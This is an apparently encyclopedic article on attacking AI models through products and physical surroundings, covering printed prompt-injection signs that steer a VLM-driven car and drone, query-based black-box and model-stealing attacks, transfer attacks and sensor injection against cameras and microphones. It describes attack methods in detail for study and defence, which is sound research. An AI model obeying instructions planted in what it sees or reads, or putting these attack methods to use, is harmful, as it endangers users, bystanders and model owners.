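# Attacking AI Models Through the Products and Physical Surroundings They Work In

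## What it means to reach a model through its product or surroundings

An attacker can reach an AI model without a copy of it or direct access to it by using a product built on the model, writing an email or web page that the product will read, or changing what the product's cameras and microphones pick up. Researchers study such attacks as part of adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer security that deals with systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early examples to 2004, when researchers showed that altered messages could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method for altering inputs so that neural networks misclassify them. Later researchers extended the idea from digital files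 to printed objects, such as spectacle frames and stickers on road signs.

An attacker with product access influences a model by using a product or service built on it, or by feeding content to that product or service. An attacker with physical access influences the model by changing the place where sensors capture its input. With direct access, by contrast, the attacker has the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or calls its programming interface.

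### A sign in front of a robot car

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text, to control a robotic car. For each picture from the car's camera, the model output a driving command such as stop or continue. When the researchers put a second robot in the car's way, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, output the command to proceed in 4.28% of cases. This rose to 87.76% with a printed sign on the obstacle urging the car onward, and to 92.50% with the sign beside the route. For InternVL, an open-source model, the rate rose from 17.40% to 54.29% with the sign on the obstacle and 42.14% with it beside the route. One of GPT-4o's explanations included a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but also gave the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe.

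During the attack, the attacker controlled the words, colours and position of a sheet of paper. The rules of the experiment prohibited touching the car or tampering with its camera feed. To design the sign, the researchers photographed the scene, pasted candidate signs into the photographs, ran the same models on them and printed what worked best. They also assumed that the attacker knew the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every input. The attack was delivered physically, but designing it relied on direct access to the model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does not require that access and tests printed prompts on ten models without any prior interaction with the target system.

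### Four levels of access

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it). In MITRE ATLAS (2026), the tactic AI Model Access (AML.TA0000) covers every way of gaining some level of access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to access to the physical environment where its data originates. Four techniques span this range.

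| Level and ATLAS technique | What the attacker can put in | What comes back | What stays hidden | Maturity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | Any input at all, tried offline | Every internal value, including how the output shifts with each small change to the input | The product's own filters, thresholds and other sensors | Demonstrated |
| Programming interface: AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Any input in the accepted format, within price and rate limits | A label, a confidence score or generated text | The weights and training data as well | Realized |
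| Product: AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | Whatever the product accepts from its users | The product's visible behaviour, sometimes traces in logs or metadata | The model's raw output as well, and often which model it is | Realized |
| Surroundings: Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Objects, text, light or sound within range of the sensors | What a bystander can see the machine do, which may be nothing | The exact image or sound that the sensor recorded as well | Demonstrated |

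MITRE defines AML.T0047, formerly ML-Enabled Product or Service, as using a product that runs on AI "under the hood" to gain access to the underlying model. AML.T0041 covers models that take in data from the real world. An adversary can influence such a model through "access to wherever the data is being collected". Product access here is slightly broader than AML.T0047 because it includes people who never open the product and only write content that it reads. MITRE classifies what they do as a separate technique, indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), which it rates Demonstrated.

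MITRE ATLAS introduced its three maturity ratings in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). Feasible means that a technique has worked in a research setting, Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized means that a real attacker has used it in an incident. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), and the ratings in the table come from data version 2026.07. Each rating reflects the best evidence so far, so a single incident is enough for Realized, and it doesn't show how often an attack happens or succeeds. The boundary between techniques also depends partly on how attacks are classified. For example, people have worn masks and wigs to commit fraud in online identity checks, which Vassilev and colleagues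 count as real-world attacks, and this could be classified as either using a product or changing what a camera sees.

In terms of information, the table runs roughly from strong attackers to weak ones. Someone with only physical access doesn't know which frame the camera will capture, and Burbano and colleagues measured how much this reduces an attack's success. In a simulated drone-landing task, signs tailored to one known image worked on 84.35% of those images but only 48.44% of new ones. Signs designed to work across many views were less successful on the images used to design them, at 72.75%, but worked on about 71% of new ones.

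But the levels describe steps in an attack, and one attacker can take several. An attacker can test an attack through a programming interface or on an offline copy, then carry it out physically later, perhaps against many devices running the same model. Many companies also rent the same few large models for their products, so a weakness an attacker finds through the interface may also affect a product they have never used.

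An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it, and grey-box in between. Burbano and colleagues call their attack black-box because it never uses the model's weights, but their attacker knows the system prompt, so grey-box seems more accurate. When comparing success rates across papers, the assumptions about the attacker are a better guide than the label.

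### From the world to the action

The camera turns light from the printed sign into a grid of pixel values. Preprocessing software may then resize, crop or compress that grid into the form the model accepts. The model combines the picture with the developer's instructions and produces text. Product logic, the ordinary software around the model, may check the text against a rule or another sensor before converting it into a command that turns the motors. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) studies sorting robots in which the model handles more of this process, planning the robot's actions from a person's command and a view of the scene.

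Burbano and colleagues write the model's share of the path as

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

where I is the image, p is the developer's text prompt and y is the output. The function f_v turns the image into numbers, f_t does the same for the prompt, and both sets of numbers land in one shared space. The language model f_l generates its answer from the two together. The attacker changes only I. Yet nothing in the formula gives p authority over words that happen to appear in I, and this is why a sign can compete with the developer's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues point to the same flaw in text-only products, which pass data and instructions to the model through a single channel.

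An outsider can intervene at the start of this path by changing the scene with a sign, a sticker or an object. An outsider can also target the sensor through sensor injection, which means sending light, sound, radio or laser signals that the sensor records as real data. The scene can then look normal to a person standing in it. Where a product works on files, the path begins with an upload, an incoming message or a web page, and a parser takes the place of the camera. Outsiders can't rewrite the preprocessing, the model or the product logic that follow, but their input has to remain effective through all three. For example, a sign that worked in the design software can fail if the camera frame is blurred, and a separate distance sensor could keep a car from driving into an obstacle whatever text the model produced. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the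 surroundings, and experiments are needed to determine how much protection it gives.

### User, author and passer-by

The user of a product chooses the input and sees the response, so they can attack by trial and error. Their usual target is the product's own rules, such as a face check, a spam filter or a chatbot's refusal to answer. An attacker can also write content that the model processes for someone else, in which case the user is the likely victim. For example, someone who emails a person with an AI assistant never logs in to the assistant and normally sees none of its answers, but the assistant may process the email with the recipient's permissions. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for control over outside material that the model takes in while it runs.

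The person who changes the scene doesn't need an account or an address to write to. Burbano and colleagues imagine an attacker who owns a rooftop and paints a message where a drone will see it, or who puts up a removable display and wipes it afterwards. The attack affects any machine that comes past. One person can take all three roles, for instance by buying a robot, testing signs on it at home and posting the best one in the street.

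A machine that disregards everything outsiders write can miss instructions and warnings it needs. A driverless car, for example, has to follow the hand-held signs of road workers directing traffic. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports two trials in which a robot arm run by GPT-4o misjudged which text mattered. In one, a user asked the arm to box a toy rabbit, and the unprotected system planned the move despite a handwritten note nearby warning of wet paint. In the other, the system refused a legitimate request because of an irrelevant piece of artwork containing a phrase about stopping and looking around.

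### What the attacker may want

An attacker's least ambitious goal is to cause any wrong output, such as a missed pedestrian or a misfiled message. Forcing a chosen action is harder because the attacker needs one particular error, such as the car going forward or the assistant sending a certain file. Other attackers want the product to leak data, which can come from the model's training material, documents connected to the product or other users' sessions. Some attackers use model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers. An attacker with a good copy can then plan further attacks offline.

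An attacker may also try to corrupt the model for everyone. If a product learns from what its users submit, outsiders can try to do this by submitting material that trains the model to behave wrongly. An attacker may instead want to stop or slow the service. Inputs that require unusually heavy computation can do this, though MITRE rates resource-intensive queries only Feasible.

An attacker's realistic goals depend heavily on what output they get back from the model. Copying a model takes many answers, so a stranger holding up a sign to a self-driving car is badly placed to do it, but may be very well placed to cause one wrong turn.

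### Inputs that deceive and inputs that instruct

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, often by changes too small for a person to notice. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or displayed, that makes a model err when it is in view. It has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that a language model processes, and the model follows them instead of the developer's or user's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the instructions are in content that the model reads while working for someone else. Physical prompt injection is a form of indirect injection that uses text a robot or vehicle can see.

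A patch succeeds because the model misperceives the scene, whereas an injected instruction can succeed even when the model reads every word correctly. In practice the two overlap, because the look of an injected instruction can matter as well as its meaning. Burbano and colleagues tested signs on DriveLM, a driving system that asks a VLM a chain of questions about the road. One sign failed, and the system correctly chose to stop for pedestrians, but the same word in different colours made it drive on.

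An attack transfers when it is built on one model and works on another. This lets an attacker without direct access to the target practise on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and send the real target only the finished attack. Burbano and colleagues use "transferability" differently, to mean success on images that weren't used to design the sign. Success on new images of a scene doesn't show that a sign will work on a different company's model. The theory of limited access covers the mathematics of transfer and of query attacks, which send inputs to the target and learn from its answers.

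### What counts as success, and as evidence

An attack succeeds at the model level when the model errs, and at the system level when the whole product does the wrong thing. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended effect, can refer to either. The robot-car percentages are model-level because the researchers took photographs under varied lighting and positions and counted the commands that the model gave. Their drone simulation gives a system-level result, since the aircraft flew and landed under the model's direction. It chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but went to the debris-strewn roof in 92% of runs when a sign declared that roof safe. This result covers the path from camera view to landing, although in simulation and in a product the researchers had put together themselves.

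A test of the model alone can overstate or understate how often an attack succeeds against the whole product. Suppose a sign is legible on 90% of approaches, misleads the model on 90% of those, and gets past the product's other checks half the time. The car then misbehaves on about 40% of approaches, though a test of the model alone would show a 90% success rate. But a moving car takes many pictures, so if one bad command is enough to cause harm, the attacker gets many tries per approach. Whether errors cancel out or accumulate depends on the product's logic, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

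Different kinds of evidence answer different questions about these attacks. Theory can establish that an attack must exist, or can't, under stated assumptions, but not whether a given product meets them. Laboratory experiments show that an effect is physically possible and let researchers vary one condition at a time, though usually with a cooperative target. A test on a product on sale includes the filters and sensors that the laboratory left out, but it covers only one version on one date. Incidents show that somebody thought an attack was worth the effort, but they over-represent attacks that defenders noticed. Real attackers also may not bother with the methods that researchers study. MITRE rates manual modification of inputs as Realized, but white-box optimisation, the academic standard, as only Demonstrated. Surveys record what defenders believe and report, so the results include their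 blind spots. Tests of defences are the easiest to overinterpret, because a defence can stop every known attack and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe many published defences that later failed in this way.

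## Theory: what an attacker can compute with limited access

The printed sign in front of the robot car, a doctored photograph and a hostile email are all attempts to solve the same problem. Let x be the original scene or document, and let d be the attacker's change to it. The attacker has to pick d from S, the set of changes they are able to make. T stands for everything that the sensor and the product's software do to the altered scene before it reaches the model f, and G is the set of outputs that would satisfy the attacker. The problem is then to

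choose d in S to maximise Pr[ f( T(x + d) ) is in G ]

where x + d just means "x with the change made". The formula contains a probability because T is partly random: nobody controls exactly where the car will be when its camera takes a picture. In an untargeted attack, G contains every output except the correct one. In a targeted attack it contains only the output that the attacker has chosen.

In the textbook attack, which is the easy version, the attacker gives an image file straight to the model, so T does nothing, and S contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a small amount ε. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, each of which the attacker can adjust separately. An attacker who has the model's weights can also compute the gradient, a list of how fast a given output's score rises as each value increases. The fast gradient sign method, one of the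 simplest white-box attacks, moves every value by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its entry in the gradient.

An attacker with only a printer can alter the pixels the paper covers, in colours the printer can produce, and has to use one pattern for every frame. Someone attacking an upload form can send any file, but the alteration has to survive compression and the file still has to pass for what the attacker presents it as. Both attackers see only the visible response to the model's output, V( f( T(x + d) ) ), which could be a list of scores, a single label, a blocked upload, a car that brakes or nothing at all.

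Shrinking S can lower the best result that any attacker could reach, while hiding the output only makes that result harder to find. Most of the theory of limited access is about how much harder it becomes.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can't compute the gradient can measure it. The obvious method is to nudge each pixel value up and down and record the change in the score, but for the image above that takes 536,406 queries for a single gradient, and an attack needs many gradients. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the pixels at once instead. The attacker generates a pattern of random noise u, sends the image with a little of u added, then sends it again with the same amount subtracted. The difference between the two scores shows whether u points uphill or downhill, and how steeply.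 Averaging over n noise patterns gives the estimate

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ P(y | x + σu_i) − P(y | x − σu_i) ] · u_i

where P(y | x) is the model's score for the target class y and σ sets the size of the nudge. For small σ, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times the slope along u_i, so each term contributes the part of the gradient that lies along one random direction. Over many directions, the average approaches the whole gradient. A rough estimate is enough, because the attacker uses only the sign of each entry, takes a small step, clips the image back to within ε of the original and measures again. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 probes per step.

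They also attacked a classifier that revealed only its top label and that label's score. The attacker can't see the target class's score unless it is the top label, so the attack starts from a picture that belongs to the target class. It then alternates between moving the picture closer to the original image and raising the target's score again before it loses first place. With a version of this method, the researchers made Google's commercial image-labelling service label a photograph of skiers as a dog, even though the service returned scores for only some of its labels and those scores weren't probabilities.

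### Working from labels alone

If the model returns only a label, most small changes to an input leave the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The useful information is at the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the label changes.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presented the first method of this kind that worked on large image classifiers. Its Boundary Attack starts from an input that already gets the wrong label, such as random noise. At each step it moves a short way in a random direction without getting further from the original image, then a short way towards the original. It keeps the move only if the label is still wrong. The step size adapts so that roughly half of the random moves succeed, a sign that the boundary is close to flat at that scale. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier,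 the attack took about 1.2 million queries to settle on its smallest change, but far fewer to find one that people would hardly notice.

The Boundary Attack wastes what it could learn from failed moves. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures as well. Their method first runs a binary search between the original image and a misclassified one to find a point x_t on the boundary. It then sends B small random variations of that point and computes

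g = (1/B) · Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) · u_b

where φ is +1 if the variation gets the label that the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't, and δ is the size of the variation. Far from the boundary every φ would be the same and the sum would be mere noise. On the boundary about half the variations land on each side, and their average points across it. Chen and colleagues proved that the expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks, provided that the boundary is smooth. The attack steps in that direction, runs another binary search back towards the original and repeats.

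The researchers tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When any wrong label would do, the median attack had to change pixel values by up to 0.057 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after 1,000 queries, and by up to 0.007 after 20,000. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, the figures were 0.329 and 0.091.

More recent methods search only for the signs of the gradient, a plus or minus for each pixel, rather than estimating its exact values. Guessing the signs at random is impractical. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that, with its constant set to 1, guarantees an even chance of a weak match (a cosine similarity of 0.1) only after about 15 trillion random guesses for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The paper's own attack relies on structure that images share. Without using any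 queries, it starts with a pattern concentrated in the spatial frequencies to which classifiers tend to be sensitive. It then flips the signs of whole patches, keeping flips that bring the boundary closer. On four commercial image-labelling services, one version averaged about 20 queries and succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with any wrong label counting as a success.

Making a model output a specific wrong label is still much harder. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuidedRay* that the attacker must first find a direction that leads to the target class. On ImageNet, a sign pattern derived from an unrelated picture led there 0.5% of the time, and one derived from a picture of the target class did so about 10% of the time. The number of example pictures therefore matters a lot. Using 30 instead of one raised the success rate within 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

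| ImageNet attack | What comes back | Goal | Largest pixel change | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Chosen label | 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 0.05 | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | Chosen label | 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | Top label | Any wrong label | 0.05 | At most 500 | 92% |
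| Yuan and colleagues | Top label | Chosen label | 0.2 | At most 5,000 | 40.2% |

The rows use different classifiers, so small differences between them mean little. But the three rows from 2018 share a classifier and a goal, and among them, hiding the scores multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial service. At that price, 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500, while twenty queries would fall within the free allowance.

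All these counts assume that the attacker can submit any image and get a consistent answer, which someone with physical access can't do. Each physical query means printing a sign, putting it up, waiting for a machine to pass and watching what it does, and the same sign may work at noon and fail at dusk. Estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 such trials, and a gradient estimate would need many success rates. Physical attackers therefore usually do their computing away from the target system.

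### A linear scorer, worked through

A much simpler model shows what an attacker gains from seeing exact scores. Suppose that a filter rates each message on 20 features and computes

score = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_20·x_20 + b

The attacker wants the 20 weights and the bias b. If the filter reveals exact scores, an input with every feature at zero has a score of b. An input with one feature at 1 and the rest at zero has a score of that feature's weight plus b. Repeating this for each feature gives the attacker all 21 parameters in 21 queries.

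Now suppose the filter reveals only whether it accepts a message, which it does when the score is above zero. The attacker starts from an accepted input a, whose score s they don't know, and changes feature i until the decision flips. If that happens after a change of t_i, then s + w_i·t_i = 0, so w_i = −s / t_i. Binary search finds t_i by halving the remaining range with each query. Ten queries narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original size, so 20 features take about 200 queries, plus a few to find a and the direction in which to move each feature. The attacker then gets the bias from the score formula at a.

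Every parameter comes out as a multiple of the unknown s. Further queries cannot determine s, because doubling all the weights and the bias would leave every decision the same. A cleverer strategy could not save many queries, because twenty unknown ratios at ten bits each make 200 bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. The method can also miss a feature whose weight is so small that no permitted value flips the decision.

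Hiding the score therefore raises the number of queries needed about tenfold, from 21 to some 200, which would hardly stop an attacker. Some email filters write a score into the headers of the messages they process, and researchers have used these scores to copy one such filter.

### Copying part of a language model

Large language models are far from linear, but their last step is. A model of this kind turns the text p so far into a list of h internal numbers, g(p), and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a logit, or raw score, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

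f(p) = softmax( W · g(p) )

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the difference in size between the two lists. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand. However long the list of logits, it contains only h independent numbers. Once an attacker has collected h such lists, each new one is a combination of the earlier ones, so the point at which this starts reveals h. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, this method gave 2,048, the true value. Factorising the collected lists also yields W itself, up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix, which corresponds to the unknown scale in the linear scorer.

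No commercial interface that the researchers knew of returned full lists of logits. But at the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they selected. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. Subtracting the reference token's log-probability and the known bias from each token's log-probability gave that token's logit relative to the reference. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the value of h for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed. They didn't extract that model's whole matrix, which they estimated would cost $2,000 to $8,000 depending on the version.

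Their attacks needed more queries as the interface returned less. Each query revealed four logits when the interface returned the top five log-probabilities, and one when it returned only the top one. When it returned none, a simple binary search on the bias took ten queries per logit, much as in the linear scorer, and the best method took 3.7. But every version needed the bias setting, and OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after the researchers told them of the attack.

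A product that returns only text normally offers neither log-probabilities nor a bias setting. An attacker could in principle still estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. But a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million replies, so estimating most of the logits this way is impractical. Even with full logits, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath the last one, because those layers aren't linear. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), which studies the theory for simpler models, likewise describes what researchers have extracted from large models as isolated components: the decoding algorithm, prompts and the last layer.

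Text does reveal a model's behaviour, though. An attacker may not care about matching the target's parameters if a model trained on the target's answers performs well enough on the same tasks. Training a model this way is called distillation, and some companies accuse competitors of doing it on a huge scale.

### Practising on a surrogate

Even an inexact copy can serve as a surrogate, whose gradients the attacker uses to build d. If d is small, the target's error measure L shifts by roughly

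L(x + d) − L(x) ≈ d · ∇L(x)

where the gradient ∇L(x) is the target's own. The attack transfers if the direction that hurts the surrogate also has a large enough component along the target's gradient. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so transfer would be very unlikely if the models had nothing in common. But models trained for the same task do have something in common. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), various researchers have found that adversarial examples carry over between networks with very different structures if their training data is similar. Attackers can improve their chances by building one change that fools several surrogates at once, since it is then less likely to depend on the quirks of any single model.

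Transfer can fail for several reasons. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) mentions that the attacker may not know what kind of data the target learned from, and that transfer also depends on the quality of the surrogate. Liu and colleagues say that attacks guided by surrogates get much weaker when the surrogate and target have different architectures, such as a convolutional network and a transformer, or when the images come from a different domain. Defenders can also train the target on adversarial examples made with other models, which Brendel and colleagues describe as highly successful against the transfer attacks in a 2017 competition.

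Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. Two models can share many weak directions and still place one particular class differently. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work that used a group of surrogates to make targeted examples for Clarifai, a commercial image service. Only 18% of them transferred, but the attack needed no queries to Clarifai, and 18% may be enough for an attacker who can make a hundred attempts. Researchers have had to run tests on cars to find out whether a pattern built on a surrogate also works there.

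### One pattern for many views

A surrogate supplies gradients but doesn't account for the randomness in T. Early adversarial images often stopped working after a slight rotation or change of scale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) notes that this fragility led some researchers to dismiss physical attacks as infeasible.

Athalye and colleagues answered them in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) with a method they named expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximises log P(y | x′), the log-probability of the target class y, while staying within ε of the original. The new method replaces both parts with averages:

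maximise E_t[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] subject to E_t[ distance( t(x′), t(x) ) ] < ε

Here t is one possible view, a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and camera noise, and E_t is the average over all such views. The attacker fixes the distribution of views in advance, so it doesn't depend on x′, and the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. A sample of m views is enough to approximate it:

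gradient ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇ log P(y | t_j(x′))

At each step, the attacker draws m new views of the current pattern, calculates how the pattern should change to do better in each view, and applies the average change. Details that help from most angles accumulate, while details that help from one angle and hurt from another largely cancel out. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how the same calculation was used to produce 3D-printed objects, with the attacker optimising the surface texture over many poses.

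This robustness makes a pattern less effective in any one view than a pattern designed for that view alone, as with the drone-landing signs designed for many views. The method also needs gradients. An attacker who replaced them with random probes would have to test each probe in many views, so a single step with 50 probes and 20 views would take 1,000 queries.

The average is only as reliable as the attacker's guess about the views. If the sample leaves out rain or the tint of a windscreen, the attacker can't tell from the average whether the pattern works in those conditions. An average can also hide differences that matter to a product. A 70% success rate could mean that the pattern works in every frame on seven approaches out of ten, or in seven frames out of ten on every approach. A car that acts only after several frames give the same result would respond very differently in the two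 cases.

### Why language models need no search

The attacks on classifiers need all this computation because nobody trained the classifier to call a picture of skiers a dog. The attacker has to search a huge space of patterns for one that happens to have this effect.

Developers train language models to carry out requests in ordinary language. When an assistant summarises an email, the attacker's text reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the user's request. The attacker's set S is every text that fits in an email, and it includes many sentences of the kind the model has learned to act on. A person can write one on the first attempt, without gradients, a surrogate model or queries.

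Database software once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into a form that expected a name. Programmers dealt with it by having the database process the command before it receives the data, so nothing in the data can become a command. Language models have no equivalent step. Developers put special markers between the parts of the sequence and train models to give less authority to text from outside, but models learn this separation through training and sometimes fail to apply it.

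If that training makes the obvious wording fail, searching becomes worthwhile again. The attacker can test variations on a surrogate or on the product itself, and the points above about scores, labels and transfer apply to this search too. The robot-car sign combined the two approaches by putting a plain instruction in a design chosen by testing.

### What the theory leaves open about whole products

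The query counts are for the best algorithms found so far. The linear scorer also has a lower bound of 200 queries, because the attacker needs 200 bits and each query returns one. Nobody has a comparable bound for the image classifiers in these experiments. In under ten years, label-only attacks went from needing hundreds of thousands of queries or more to needing a few dozen, at least when any wrong label will do, so a limit of 1,000 queries per user per day isn't guaranteed to be safe.

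The proofs also depend on conditions that a product may not meet. Chen and colleagues assume a smooth boundary and a truthful label for every query. A product may round its scores, add randomness, switch models without notice or suspend an account that submits hundreds of nearly identical images. Carlini and colleagues assume that the interface reveals nothing except its answers, but a real product might well leak other clues that help the attacker, such as response times.

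With sensor fusion, the attacker may need a single change d that deceives both a camera and a radar, and there may be very few such changes, or none. The formula can express this requirement but can't show whether any change meets it.

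## Laboratory experiments: false signals sent into sensors

Sensor injection often works because sensors respond to more than their designers intended. *SoK*, a review of attacks on sensor hardware by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), divides the signals that cause these unintended responses into two groups. Out-of-range signals are of the right type but have the wrong strength or frequency. Very bright light, for example, holds a light sensor at its maximum reading whatever the scene looks like. A sensor can also report a fast vibration as a slow one. A converter that samples a voltage 1,000 times a second can give the same numbers for a 1,010 Hz vibration as for a 10 Hz one, if the filter in front of it lets the faster vibration through. Cross-field signals are of the wrong type. Sound can shake the moving parts of a motion sensor, and a wire inside a device can act as an antenna for radio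 waves. Datasheets rarely mention either kind of response because manufacturers mostly test sensors with the signals they are meant to measure.

### Cameras

The most direct way to falsify a picture is to add light. The survey *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023) describes an attack in which a projector casts a computed pattern onto an object, changing the texture the camera records. In *GhostImage* (2020), the projector points at the camera. Some of its light reflects inside the lens and forms ghost images elsewhere in the picture, while the automatic exposure adjusts to the bright source. The researchers modelled both effects and searched for the patterns most likely to make an image classifier err. Their success rate was as high as 100%, but it depended on the distance between projector and camera.

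Infrared light can have a similar effect without people seeing it, because many camera sensors register wavelengths just beyond human vision. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments that reflected infrared light off road signs, and others that aimed light pulses at a camera to change the apparent colour of a traffic light. Another experiment shone two bright lights at a stereo camera, which calculates distance from the offset between two pictures, and caused it to calculate the wrong distance.

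A camera with a rolling shutter records a picture row by row, so a flickering light can leave bands across it. If reading all the rows takes a thirtieth of a second and a lamp flickers 600 times a second, the lamp goes through 20 cycles during the readout. The picture then contains 20 bright bands and 20 dark ones, although a person sees steady light. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) uses this effect to make physical adversarial examples.

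In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) directed electromagnetic interference, rather than light, at the analogue circuits of CMOS sensors, the type in most digital cameras. Rainbow-coloured artefacts appeared in the pictures, remained after the camera's image processing, and caused object detectors to make significant errors. Such interference also affects the pixels that manufacturers shield from light to measure the sensor's black level. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes monitoring those pixels for signs of an attack.

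Sound can blur a picture by disrupting the camera's image stabiliser, which measures the camera's motion with inertial sensors and shifts the lens or image sensor to cancel it. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues played ultrasound at the inertial sensors' resonant frequency. The sensors registered motion while the camera was still, and the stabiliser's correction blurred the picture. In *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues put the attack's success rate against popular object detectors at nearly 100%, but note that ultrasound fades quickly in air.

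They tried frequencies up to 200 Hz, which travel farther, on a webcam with no stabiliser. The camera filmed 100 photographs on a monitor for three seconds each while a loudspeaker played a steady tone, and the object detector YOLO11 analysed the video. At 20–30 Hz and 155–180 Hz the detection rate fell by nearly 10%, probably because parts of the camera resonated. The detector sometimes missed an object and sometimes reported a person where there was none. The loss is small, and the researchers counted detections with at least 50% confidence, which isn't the same as counting the objects found. Because they fixed the camera rigidly to the loudspeaker, the experiment shows that vibration harms detection, but not whether sound from across a street can cause that much vibration.

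In an experiment by He and colleagues, deliberate scratches on a camera's transparent cover made a bright light, such as a car's headlight, spread into a streak across the picture. A model that estimates depth from a single image treats the streak as part of the scene. On nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, simulated scratches made vehicles seem up to 32% closer or 36% farther away, so a car 50 metres ahead could appear to be 34 or 68 metres away. Tests with scratched acrylic and glass covers also produced errors well above the model's normal variation. The attacker has to know roughly how the camera is built and reach it once, but doesn't need to send a signal or be present when the error occurs. The scratch has no effect until a suitable light falls on it, and an inspector could easily take it for ordinary wear.

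### Microphones

People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz, and a device's audio circuits should filter them out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, got spoken commands past the filter by using a flaw in the microphone and amplifier that come before it. Ideally their output would be proportional to their input. In practice it also contains a small squared term:

s_out = A·s_in + B·s_in²

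Here A and B depend on the hardware. The attacker takes a recorded command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone with frequency f:

s_in = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Squaring this gives one part at around twice the ultrasonic frequency and another equal to ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)². The filter removes the first part but keeps the second, which contains the command at ordinary speech frequencies. The speech recogniser then processes a slightly distorted recording of the command, though nobody in the room heard it.

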